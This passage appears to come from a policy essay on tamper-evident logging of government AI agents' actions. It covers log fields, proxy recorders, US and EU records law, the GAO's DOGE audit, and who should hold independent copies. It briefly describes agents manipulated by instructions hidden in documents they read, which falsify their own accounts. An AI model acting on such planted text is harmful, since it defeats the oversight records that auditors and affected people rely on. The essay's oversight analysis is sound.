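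In an emergency, a system that closes a flood barrier cannot wait for a committee's server to come back online. Syta and colleagues describe a possible exception to the signature requirement in a different setting, where a manufacturer wants to prevent a government from forcing it to send secretly altered updates to people's devices. The devices require many signatures for an automatic update, but few or none if the user unlocks the device and starts the update by hand. This exception also makes it pointless for witnesses to extort the manufacturer by refusing to sign.

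In an emergency, a named official could authorise a government AI to act without the usual receipts. The recorder would mark the entry as an emergency and send it to the custodians as soon as possible. Officials might start using this route for convenience, but custodians could count the emergency entries and ask for an explanation if the number rose.

Another option is to let every action go ahead and require its entry to reach the custodians within a fixed time afterwards. Certificate Transparency mostly works this way, because a log operator can sign a promise to add a certificate before adding it. Laurie and colleagues calculate that someone could use a fraudulent certificate for up to twice the permitted delay before auditors could see it, because the operator could take the full delay to add the certificate and also show auditors a tree head that is already that old.

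If a log breaks its promise to include an entry, the omission will be discovered only if someone outside the log has kept a copy of the promise. Website certificates contain these promises, so anyone who receives a certificate can later demand to see the log entry. A benefits agency could print a similar code on its decision letters, which would give claimants evidence that an entry should exist. But people get no letter when an AI system searches their files, so they would have nothing to compare with the log.

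A government would probably use both arrangements. Requiring a receipt before acting suits decisions such as stopping a payment, where a second's delay is harmless but a missing record could do serious harm. For rapid searches and commands to machines, a deadline of a few minutes after the action would be more practical, though it would give the agency time to decide what to leave out.

### When an alarm means a fault

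In August 2023, according to Educated Guesswork, the certificate company DigiCert had to retire one of its logs because of a bit flip in an entry. A bit flip is an accidental change of a single binary digit in a computer's memory or storage.

One flipped bit in entry 3 of the agency's log would fail the same checks as a deliberate change to the reason recorded there, so the checks cannot distinguish accidental damage from tampering. The operator cannot always repair the damage, either. If it has already signed a tree head that covers the damaged entry, restoring the correct text changes the top hash, and the next consistency proof fails.

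Other faults can look like an attempt to withhold entries. In November 2023, an outage kept Cloudflare's log from adding thousands of certificates before the deadline. Valsorda warns that if his directory lost a key's original text and had only its hash, outsiders could not tell whether the text was lost or he was refusing to hand over a malicious key.

Software bugs can also trigger alarms. When Valsorda announced his new log design in 2024, Andrew Ayer connected his monitoring service to 15 public logs that used it. At least ten of them had signed a tree head with the wrong top hash for an empty log. Valsorda traced the error to a code library that defined an empty log differently from the official rules.

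Custodians should therefore expect faults, and expect some officials to blame deliberate changes on faults. Full copies help tell the two apart. A flipped bit usually garbles one character in one copy, whereas a change from "did not answer a review letter" to "undeclared earnings" leaves a readable sentence that somebody must have written. After an alarm, the custodians should save both versions and the signed tree heads, compare their own copies, and ask the agency to explain by a fixed date.

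The agency also needs a way to keep logging after a fault. A certificate authority can switch to another log, but a benefits agency may have only one. Laurie and colleagues describe how an operator can close a log by accepting no more entries and publishing a final tree head, so that nobody can add entries undetected. The agency could make that tree head the first entry in a new log, so that the custodians could follow the record from one log to the next.

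## What should each entry contain, and who should write it?

The recorder writes an entry before anyone knows what a later dispute will be about. When the agent stopped the disability payment in March, nobody expected the reason to matter in September. If the recorder had stored only the claim number and the word "stopped", every custodian would have an accurate copy of the entry, but the judge couldn't use it to find out why the agent stopped the payment.

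### The fields of an entry

An entry with nine fields would cover most of what could come up at the appeal:

| Field | Entry for the stopped payment | Question an investigator can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 10:42:07 | Had the deadline for answering the review letter passed? |
| System and model version | The benefits agent, its model version and its settings | Which other claimants' cases went through the same version? |
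| Instructions | The official's request to stop the payment because of the unanswered letter, and the agent's standing instructions | What did the agency ask the agent to do? |
| Data consulted | The claimant's file and the register of incoming post | Did the agent look at any earnings data? |
| Tools called | The payment system's "stop" command, with the claim number | What did the agent actually request? |
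| Output | The reason the agent wrote in the claimant's file | What reason did the file contain in March? |
| Authorising human | The official's staff number, and whether she approved this particular case | Whom should the judge question? |
| Legal authority claimed | The regulation on unanswered review letters | Did the agency have the power to stop the payment on this ground? |
| Effect | Payment status changed from "active" to "stopped" | Did the command work, and when did the claimant lose her money? |

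The data field could help the judge even if the official's instruction was vague. If undeclared earnings were the real reason in March, somebody probably looked at earnings data first. An entry that lists only the claimant's file and the post register would make the agency's September account harder to believe, although the official could have checked the earnings herself in a system the recorder does not cover.

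The instructions field should contain more than the official's request. An agent also works from standing instructions, which the agency writes once and applies to every case, and these might include a rule about unanswered letters. To avoid copying the standing instructions into every entry, the recorder could store a hash of them, as long as the custodians receive one full copy of each version.

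The entry should also record exactly what the human authorised. An official who approved the individual case should be able to explain why, but one who started a batch of 900 may never have seen the claimant's name. The legal authority listed is only the agency's claim, and the agency may have misread the regulation. But because the claim has been on record since March, the agency cannot quietly switch to a better one in September.

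The recorder cannot fill in the effect at the same time as the other fields. If the payment system waits for receipts before it acts, the entry has to reach the custodians before the payment stops. The recorder later adds a second entry with the result and the number of the first entry. If the second entry never arrives, the custodians know to ask what happened to the command.

The table omits the model's explanation of its own reasoning. An agency could record that too, but such explanations can be unreliable, so an investigator should treat them as claims to check. Several of the other fields contain personal data. In place of that data, the recorder could enter a salted commitment, which is a hash of the data mixed with a secret random value, so that the agency can reveal the data later.

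### Where to record an action

The agent itself is the easiest recorder to use, because it already has the official's request and the claimant's file and can write a readable summary of what it did. But if the agent is mistaken about what it did, the entry will be wrong too. Someone who can manipulate the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads, can also manipulate its account. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a similar weakness in current practice, where the application that decides what an agent may do also carries out the action and keeps the log. A manipulated agent can get around the limits, and outsiders can't verify that anyone applied them.

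A better place to record the agent's actions is the software that carries out its requests. To stop a payment, an agent has to produce a structured request, known as a tool call, which another program executes. If every tool call passes through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the systems it uses, the proxy can record the exact command and claim number, whatever the agent later reports. However, the proxy can record only the requests that pass through it, and its record may not show whether the payment really stopped.

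The payment database has the best evidence of the effect, because the change happens there. It can also record changes that a person or another program made without going through the proxy. But it may record little more than an account name, the old value and the new one. This problem is worse in operating system logs. *Right to History* explains that Linux's audit system records which files a program opens and which programs it starts, but cannot connect these to an agent's task or to the permission it was using. An administrator can also edit those logs without leaving a trace.

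The main recorder therefore belongs in the proxy, with the database as a check on it. If the proxy's log for March contains 1,000 commands to stop payments, but the database shows 1,003 payments stopped from the agent's account, at least three stops reached the database by another route. Someone may have used the agent's password, or a programmer may have left an old connection open. If the database shows only 997, some of the commands failed or somebody removed the evidence that they worked.

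Totals can agree by accident, because one missing command and one extra command cancel out. The proxy should attach the entry number to each command, and the database should store that number with the change, so that the two sources can be matched case by case. The comparison also requires different people to control the two sources. An administrator with access to both could delete the record of a payment stop from each, unless the entry had already reached the custodians.

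### Two prototypes

Researchers have designed recorders along these lines, but both of the systems described here are research projects.

PunkGo, the prototype in *Right to History*, keeps the log in a separate program called the kernel. An agent submits each action to the kernel, which checks whether the agent has permission and enough of its activity budget left, adds an entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. For actions that need approval, the kernel records the request, waits for a human to decide and then records the decision, which gives an investigator good evidence of who authorised what.

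The tests ran on a desktop computer. The kernel typically took 0.7 milliseconds to record an action that only read something, about half the time it took for other actions. In one test, the author bypassed the kernel and changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and the check against the original top hash failed, as it should. In another, the author submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions. The kernel recorded the 15 permitted actions and rejected the other five without recording them.

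That last result would be a drawback for a government, because an auditor would want to know if a benefits agent repeatedly tried to open tax files it had no right to see. *Right to History* describes the omission as a deliberate trade-off, saying that each attempt uses up some of the agent's budget. But in the published sequence of steps, the kernel rejects a forbidden action before reserving any budget, so it is unclear what the attempt would use up. The design does allow rejected attempts to be logged as an optional kind of entry.

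PunkGo also slows down as the log grows. With 10,000 entries, producing an inclusion proof took about 19 milliseconds, because the software loads every hash before picking out the few it needs. The author tried to test it with 100,000 entries and found this impractical. An agency logging 400 actions a second would reach that size in just over four minutes. The author thinks PunkGo is fast enough for one person's agents, which might take a few hundred to a few thousand actions a day, and that the loading problem can be fixed.

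The more basic limitation is that the kernel relies on what the agent reports. An agent runs programs outside the kernel, then submits hashes of each program's input and output and a code showing whether it succeeded. The kernel checks the format of these details, but not whether the hashes correspond to real data. It also does not confine the agent, so its guarantee of completeness covers only the actions that agents submit. *Right to History* suggests comparing agents' reports with the operating system's own records, but leaves this for future work.

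Mandato, which Racioppi presented in August 2026, addresses this by putting the recorder in a proxy. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the payment system. The real payment system accepts connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot reach it directly. Neither the agent nor the payment system has to be modified.

The proxy compares each tool call with a "mandate", a permission that a responsible person has digitally signed. For the benefits agent, a mandate might work like this:

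- The head of payments signs it, and it names the agent and its model version.
- It permits the "stop payment" command only with a reason from a fixed list.
- It requires an official to confirm each stop, and allows no more than 50 a day.
- It expires on 31 March.

If a call meets every condition, the proxy lets it through or, for commands that need confirmation, asks an official first. Otherwise it blocks the call. The proxy decides by fixed rules, without any AI model. Either way, it records the time, the call, the outcome, the exact mandate it applied and the result of each check. These entries document the human and the legal authority better than PunkGo's do. The mandate shows who allowed the agent to act, and their signature makes that hard for them to deny. If someone later approves a blocked action, the approval becomes a new entry and the old one stays unchanged.

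A mandate does not ensure that the recorded reason is true. An official who picks "undeclared earnings" from the list satisfies the rule even if the claimant had none. Racioppi acknowledges this limit. He also acknowledges that an operator could suppress entries before the next checkpoint, when the proxy secures a batch of entries with an outside timestamp. He suggests shorter intervals between checkpoints or outside signatures as remedies.

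Racioppi reports a plan for testing Mandato but no results, so its overhead has not been measured. The target is for Mandato to delay 95% of automatically approved calls by at most 5% of a typical tool's running time. He also plans to restart the proxy and interrupt its decision service during use, then compare the calls that reached the other systems with the entries in the log. He would count any missing entry as a defect. A third test would measure how long an independent verifier needs to check a million records.

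Neither design would reliably capture the official's instruction, which the disability case depends on. Mandato's proxy sits between the agent and its tools, so the official's request to the agent doesn't pass through it. PunkGo receives actions from the agent, so it would have the request only if the agent passed it on. An agency would need another recorder at the program officials use to instruct the agent.

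### What US agencies must keep

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions. Agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how these rules apply to AI. Its covering note, Fischer's *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (21 August 2026), states that the guidance sets no policy on AI governance, privacy or security.

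Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends largely on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or storing it in an agency system. The reason in the claimant's file would very probably count, because the agency relied on it to stop a payment. It is less certain whether the instructions and searches behind that reason would count.

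The guidance treats these as part of an "audit trail", a log of what users asked an AI system and what came back. An agency that only keeps the trail within the AI system has not created a federal record, but the trail becomes one if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. The claimant appeals in September, but until somebody starts to investigate, the agency may treat the March trail as a non-record and delete it without approval from the National Archives. Some products also let individual users switch the trail on or off.

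The agency can also delete some federal records quickly. It may destroy "transitory" records as soon as it has finished with them. These are records it needs for less than 180 days and does not need for legal or financial obligations. It may destroy "intermediary" records, which it used to create a later record, once the later one exists. A benefits decision should not count as transitory, since a person's income and right of appeal depend on it. But an agency might argue that the agent's searches and drafts were only steps towards the decision, and therefore intermediary.

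The claimant's lawyer could find support in the same guidance. Agencies' policies on AI records must make "proper scrutiny by the Congress" possible and protect the rights of the people affected. The National Archives also gives the example of an agency that requires staff to keep the prompts they use in AI searches for freedom of information requests, because the agency may later have to describe the search in a formal declaration. But each agency decides for itself which records to keep, and an agency with something to hide has a reason to keep fewer.

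The guidance covers AI that helps people write and research. The common uses it lists are answering questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text. It does not list agents that take actions such as stopping a payment. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge, and a House bill from September 2026 concerns standards for AI agent logs. Forethought's proposal to treat logs of government AI use as federal records would more directly settle whether the logs can be deleted, though the agency would still hold the only copy.

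Poor records already make much simpler tools hard to oversee. In 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that it was impossible to measure how widely AI chat tools were used in clinical care. A count based on audit trails that each employee can switch off would be unreliable.

### Records in the White House

A different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, covers the records of the president and his White House staff. On 1 April 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, declared it unconstitutional. The office concluded that the president "need not further comply with its dictates", according to Point of Order's *OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026). The White House then narrowed its rules on what staff had to preserve. The historians and the watchdog group who sued alleged that the new policy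 exempted messages on non-official accounts, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump* reports.

On 20 May, Judge John Bates found that the Presidential Records Act was probably constitutional and imposed only a minimal burden on the president. He ordered the Executive Office of the President and several officials, but not the president or vice president, to follow the Act's rules on preserving and disposing of records. American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026), an account by one of the plaintiffs, lists the US DOGE Service among the bodies the order covers. This coverage matters for AI because the federal inventory leaves out the systems deployed through DOGE.

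The administration appealed, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 16 October. According to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), the administration's lawyers argued that the papers belong to the president, and that keeping them all is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking frankly. The judges appeared unconvinced. Foretek (2026), in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*, reported that they "hounded" the government's lawyer while looking for a limit to the president's authority over his documents. In June, Bates had paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends, but left his order in force.

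If the higher courts side with the administration, a president could claim that a log of AI actions in the White House belongs to him along with his other papers. A narrower ruling could also affect the log. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who spoke to KJZZ, thinks Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" law on preserving records, but he doubts that the parts of the present Act giving Congress automatic access are constitutional. His objection would be stronger against a log that sent copies to a congressional committee immediately.

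### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a log of actions. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their life. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies or bodies that develop the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Public authorities that deploy such systems must also register them.

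A benefits agent like the one in the disability case would probably be high-risk, because the high-risk uses listed in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a copy of the original law, include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. But the six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an appeal. If the agent stopped the payment on 12 March, an agency that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the entry before a hearing on 20 September. Article 19 does require a period suited to the system's purpose, and other EU or national laws may require longer, so a claimant could argue that a benefits agency should keep its logs until the time for appeals has passed.

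For most systems, the Act leaves the contents of the log open. For remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a camera with a database, *Article 12* requires at least the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These correspond to the time, data and human fields in the table. The log doesn't have to include the legal authority or what the police did with the match. It also doesn't have to include the input for unsuccessful searches, so someone whose face the system checked without finding a match might not appear in it.

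Racioppi argues that what matters under Article 12 is being able to show that a log is complete and unaltered. That is a reasonable aim, but the article does not require logs to be tamper-evident or copied outside the agency. Its basic requirement is automatic recording, which a plain file that the agency's administrators can edit could satisfy.

These duties also start later than planned. *Right to History*, published in February 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the date they become enforceable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, moved to 2 December 2027.

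The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. An intelligence service with its own search agent therefore has no duty under Article 12 to log what the agent looks up. If a benefits agency and an intelligence service shared an agent, the benefits agency's use should still fall under the Act, because the agent would not be used exclusively for national security.

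## Who should hold the copies, and can the executive refuse to send them?

In the disability case, the judge could ask for the March entry because three outside bodies already had it. Outside auditors usually have to ask the executive for its records, and the executive may not answer. In September 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, reported that none of the six agencies in an 18-month audit had supplied everything it asked for.

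### The audit of DOGE's access

The audit concerned the teams that federal agencies had set up, under an executive order, to carry out the work of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting unit. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports that the request came from five Democratic lawmakers and the ranking members of several committees. A ranking member is the most senior member from the minority party. GAO asked the agencies which systems the teams could use and what they could do in them. It also asked how the agencies had made sure that the teams followed the rules on IT security. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) and Bracken's article give the following picture:

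| Agency | What it told GAO | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | The team had various levels of access to eight systems. Six members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training | Evidence that the other members completed the training |
| Department of Education | Two of the six members had access to its systems. Five signed the rules of behaviour | The level of access, and the sixth signature |
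| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Two members took privacy and security training. One background check was under way and another dated from 2017 | Whether the 2017 check had a favourable result |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | The team had access to some systems | Any information on security controls |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing on either question | Everything |
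| Department of Veterans Affairs | Nothing on either question | Everything |

The first four agencies reported that DOGE staff had access to more than 23 systems for managing contracts, grants, staff and money. The systems also contained personal information, but GAO could not establish whether DOGE staff could view it or change any data. The CFPB and the SEC said they had found no security or privacy incidents involving DOGE staff. According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, the auditors could not check this because neither agency let them into the systems that track incidents and user activity.

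The CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Education cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it. The CFPB also called the audit a "fishing expedition". NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to do an audit at a ranking member's request.

GAO replied that the law gave it a right to the information and that none of these reasons diminished that right. The same agencies had given GAO similar information for earlier audits, and GAO had to keep the information as confidential as they did. GAO had already answered the point about lawsuits in an audit of job cuts at the CFPB. Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026) quotes a footnote in which GAO told the bureau that litigation did not limit its right of access under section 716 of title 31 of the US Code.

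NOAA's objection has some basis in the next section, 717, which mentions requests from committees but not from individual members. But section 717 also lets GAO start an evaluation on its own initiative, so GAO did not need the request.

Two earlier audits of DOGE's access produced clearer answers because the agencies handed over more records. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO reviewed sign-in logs and access request forms and found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered any of the systems. Officials said the staff had never picked up their laptops.

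At the Treasury, GAO found that one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data from three payment systems. FedScoop's *DOGE duo ducked security rules during Treasury stint, GAO finds* reports that officials had also inadvertently given this employee temporary power to create, change and delete data in one of them. GAO found no evidence of changes, but it found that a DOGE employee had sent an unencrypted file with information about 350 people outside the bureau.

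### What automatic copies would have changed

The audit was about people logging in to computers, so a log of AI actions would have helped only where the DOGE teams worked through AI systems. Suppose a team member at the SEC had used an agent to search the contracts system. GAO would have received an entry as each search happened, with the person's staff number, the data consulted and any change the agent made. GAO could then have used its copies to check the SEC's statement that there had been no incidents.

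The agencies' reasons for refusing would have mattered less. A lawsuit that began in the summer could not have held back an entry GAO had received in the spring. NOAA's argument about ranking members would have been irrelevant because nobody would have needed to request the entries. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had been required to send a signed tree head every hour, GAO would have noticed within the hour when it stopped.

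GAO would still have had to ask about security training, background checks and signed rules of behaviour, because these are not AI actions. The log would also not have recorded the unencrypted Treasury file if a person sent it by ordinary email. An agency could record human logins in the same way, but that would be a larger scheme.

### Comparing the custodians

A custodian might have to keep the entries, understand them, and tell somebody who can act, and no single body is well placed to do all three. The table compares the main US candidates.

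| Custodian | Who chooses and can remove its head | Who funds it | Capacity and clearance | Whom it can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | President nominates and Senate confirms; only Congress can start a removal | Congress | Nearly 3,000 staff, including technology auditors; some have clearance | Congress and the public |
| Congressional committees | Voters elect the members; the majority party picks the chair | Congress | Small staffs, some with clearance | Other members and the public |
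| Inspectors general | President, in the large departments | Congress | Investigators who know the agency's systems; many have clearance | The agency's head and Congress |
| Federal courts | President nominates judges and Senate confirms; only Congress can remove them, by impeachment | Congress | Used to keeping sealed files, but few technical staff | The parties to a case, and the public through rulings |
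| National Archives | President nominates and Senate confirms; president can remove | Congress | Experts in preserving records, not in auditing AI | The public, when access rules allow |
| State auditors | State voters, legislatures or governors | The state | Varies; few have federal clearance | The state legislature and the public |
| Civil society groups | Their own boards | Donors or members | Varies; usually no clearance | Anyone |

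GAO is the strongest candidate to read the entries as well as store them. It already audits government computer systems and, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, has a budget of more than $900 million.

A congressional committee has more political weight, but the majority party controls its hearings and usually its subpoenas. If the same party holds the White House, the chair may not want to examine the logs. Maxine Waters, the ranking Democrat on the House committee that oversees the CFPB, asked the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, whether he had a record of all the data DOGE had accessed. He did not answer, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats grill Vought over DOGE’s CFPB data dives*. A law that sent copies to committees should therefore give the chair and the ranking member the same access.

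*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) offers one design, a Congressional AI Research Office that would assess AI systems the executive plans to use. Its experts would mostly work in separate majority and minority teams, with some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have significant protections. O'Keefe says the office would need cleared staff and secure computers. The same staff and computers would suit a custodian of the logs.

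Courts are better suited to keeping a copy of the log than to searching it, because judges normally wait for somebody to bring a case. A judge who had already searched the agency's entries for misconduct might also seem biased when a claimant appealed. The court's registry could keep the entries sealed until a judge asked for one. In the United States, an ordinary federal court should hold the copy, because the first hearing on a disability claim is usually before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency.

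An inspector general can question the agency's staff and inspect the recorder, which would be difficult for the other custodians. The National Archives could keep the entries for decades. But the president can dismiss both the inspector general and the head of the Archives.

State auditors and civil society groups are further from the president's control, but a benefits agency should not send a charity the details of a disability claim. Both would be better suited to being witnesses, since witnesses never see the claims. A state auditor might also hold full entries for a programme that the state helps to run.

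### Who can dismiss a custodian

American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* reports that the administration dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in the first week of President Trump's second term. American Oversight campaigns and litigates against the administration, but a federal judge, Ana Reyes, agreed in September 2025 that the dismissals broke the law, because the president had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and his reasons. But she declined to reinstate the inspectors general, noting that he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

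In June 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder for Congress to protect executive branch officials from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent and cast doubt on similar protections at dozens of other agencies. On the same day, the court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors. It left open how far the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by agency heads.

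Congress can still create a body for its own use. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. A custodian that only stored entries, checked them and reported to Congress would fit that description well. The court said an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties", which a custodian would not do. But the court declined to define executive power fully, so a custodian would be safer in the legislative branch than in a new executive commission.

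A custodian in the legislative branch is limited in what it can do, however. If the payment system had to wait for a receipt from GAO, GAO could stop the agency from acting by withholding one. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the comptroller general, who heads GAO, could not exercise executive power, because Congress can remove him. One solution would be for GAO's software to issue a receipt automatically for every correctly formed entry, with no official able to refuse. A more cautious law would have agencies send copies to GAO but get their receipts from witnesses outside Congress.

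GAO's independence also depends on who leads it. By law, a commission of ten lawmakers from both parties recommends at least three candidates for comptroller general (Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). The president then nominates someone, who serves a 15-year term if the Senate confirms them.

In November 2026, the White House nominated Eric Ueland without a list from the commission. Ueland is deputy to Vought, who heads OMB, the president's budget office. Vought once said that GAO "shouldn't exist", according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. Ueland told senators that he would be impartial and would not be a "lackey". Senator James Lankford, a Republican, thought that the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure that it had followed the spirit.

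IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) reports that a Senate committee advanced Ueland's nomination to lead GAO by 8–7 on 1 December, and that 540 former GAO employees had asked for the bipartisan procedure instead. Ueland still needed a vote of the full Senate. He is the budget official who suggested using AI to keep the government's work in line with the president's wishes. If he were confirmed and GAO became a custodian, he would be responsible for checking the kind of AI use he had recommended.

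Even a hostile Congress could not easily remove a comptroller general, because removal takes either impeachment or a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* cites a budget analyst's view that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they held both chambers and the presidency.

### Why five custodians may count as one

Suppose a law required copies to go to the benefits agency's inspector general, the National Archives, the Treasury, the Justice Department and OMB. These five bodies have separate offices, computers and signing keys. But the president can dismiss the head of each one, so a single presidential order could get all five to sign a false log or delete their copies. Adding another executive department would protect against a fire or a software fault, but not against such an order.

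A mixed group can have the same weakness. With a quorum of four out of five, three compliant signers are enough to create a split view, so the quorum doesn't protect against the president if three of the signers answer to him. At most one of the five should come from the executive branch.

Keeping the text of an entry is easier, because one honest custodian is enough. An inspector general is a useful extra holder of full copies, even if their signature doesn't count. The independent custodians should not all depend on the same party leaders or the same budget. GAO and a committee chair both belong to Congress, and one party may control Congress for years. Adding a court, the minority party's staff, or a witness with its own funding would make the group more independent.

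### How Germany's court of audit compares

In a parliamentary system, the government normally has a majority in parliament, so committees controlled by that majority have less reason to expose the government's mistakes. Germany relies partly on its Federal Court of Audit, the *Bundesrechnungshof*, for oversight. Article 114 of the constitution gives the court's members the independence of judges. The two houses of parliament elect its president on the government's proposal for a single 12-year term, and the government cannot dismiss the president over an audit it dislikes.

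Section 95 of Germany's Federal Budget Code requires public bodies to give the Federal Court of Audit the documents it considers necessary, within a set time. The opposition can also seek documents through a committee of inquiry, which Article 44 of the constitution requires the Bundestag to set up if a quarter of its members ask for one. A minority in the US House, by contrast, would usually have to persuade a committee chair first.

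The government has some influence over the court through its role in proposing the court's president. The court can report what it finds but cannot order a ministry to reverse a decision. It gets most documents by requesting them, so a ministry could alter a file before the request arrives. The court would make a better custodian than a US inspector general because its members are harder to remove, but it would need automatic copies for the same reason GAO would.

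### The dispute over Congress's powers

Supporters of a mandatory log can rely on Congress's control of spending and its power to investigate how the executive carries out the law. Congress also often tells agencies what procedures to follow. The Congressional Research Service cites the Administrative Procedure Act and the Paperwork Reduction Act as examples, and says that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of such general rules. A duty to send out each entry could be another such rule, because the agency would still decide whether to stop the payment.

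*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) bases a proposal on the spending power. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, is responding to Rozenshtein's idea of an AI system that spreads the president's preferences through the government. He thinks the bigger change would be a model in the Oval Office that draws information from the agencies and advises the president directly. Few existing rules would restrict it, because most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president does not have to follow.

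DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund the development or operation of such a model unless it created and preserved enough prompts, outputs and logs to meet the president's duties under the Presidential Records Act. This condition would leave the logs in the White House, so Congress would also have to require the White House to send copies elsewhere. Congress should list the required records in the condition itself, because the administration regards the Act as unconstitutional.

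O'Keefe would go further and prohibit AI in certain "Protected Use Cases" until Congress approved a particular system. His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the domestic use of the military. The procedure would have four main steps:

1. The executive develops and tests the system, which would not need special approval.
2. The president sends Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and the means of overseeing it.
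3. The two branches negotiate changes.
4. Congress passes an ordinary law that allows this deployment but leaves the general prohibition in place.

Congress could make sending copies to outside custodians a condition of approval. O'Keefe suggests that Congress might require reports, which other AI systems could produce automatically, and that approval could lapse if the executive broke the conditions. He wants to exempt much of the government's work, so his scheme probably wouldn't cover an agent that administers disability payments, and a log for benefits would need a separate law.

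O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that its approval process could slow useful technology. A log would require less of Congress after the first vote, since members would not have to judge each new model. But the law would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

The case against the log begins with the president's control of the executive branch. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that the power to dismiss subordinates keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". On this view, voters can blame the president for a bad benefits policy only if he is free to run the agency. If officials knew that a hostile committee would immediately see every AI action, they might become too cautious or follow the committee's wishes instead of the president's.

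GAO poses a further problem for people who hold this view because nobody elects the comptroller general, who serves for almost four presidential terms. Vought has called the office "a quasi-legislative independent entity". In a letter about its budget, CFPB (2025) accused GAO of the "weaponization" of spending law for political purposes. If GAO held a live record of the president's work, it could choose when to criticise him without ever facing voters.

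Supporters would reply that GAO works for an elected Congress and cannot give the benefits agency orders. That reply works well for stored copies, but less well for receipts that an agency must have before it acts. It also doesn't address the worry that officials would become too cautious. Making majority and minority staff wait to read routine entries would reduce the pressure on officials, while the custodians would still receive the text immediately.

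A stronger objection is executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications with his advisers confidential. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognised the privilege but made President Nixon surrender his tapes for a criminal trial. Three years later, it upheld a law giving the government control of his papers, partly because archivists within the executive branch would screen them. A log sent straight to Congress would lack that safeguard.

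The conflict is narrower for a log of AI actions than for a record of everything the president types. If DiNapoli's model only advised the president, the advice would not be an AI action, because it would have no effect outside the system. If the model searched an agency's database for him, the search would count as an action, and the instructions field in its log entry might reveal what he was considering. Congress could let the White House seal that field before sending it and require a court order to open it. The president's lawyers would find it much harder to claim privilege over an entry showing that an AI system stopped a disability payment.

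### Who would have to go to court

An agency that refuses GAO's request can currently wait for GAO to act. Section 716 allows the comptroller general to sue after a formal request and two 20-day waiting periods. But the president or the director of OMB can block a suit over some internal deliberations and law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

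A court might also dismiss a suit for lack of standing, the right to bring the case. In 2002, Judge Bates, who later issued the order on presidential records, dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force on that ground. In 2017, Congress restated GAO's right to sue, but that might not persuade every judge. The agency keeps the records while the case is pending, so it benefits from delay.

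A law requiring copies to be sent automatically would put more of this burden on the executive. The custodians would already have the March entry, and if the White House thought it was privileged, it would have to ask a court to seal the entry and explain why. The custodians would keep their copies in the meantime. The judge hearing the disability appeal could then rule on one identified entry, instead of a broad request for records whose contents only the agency knew.

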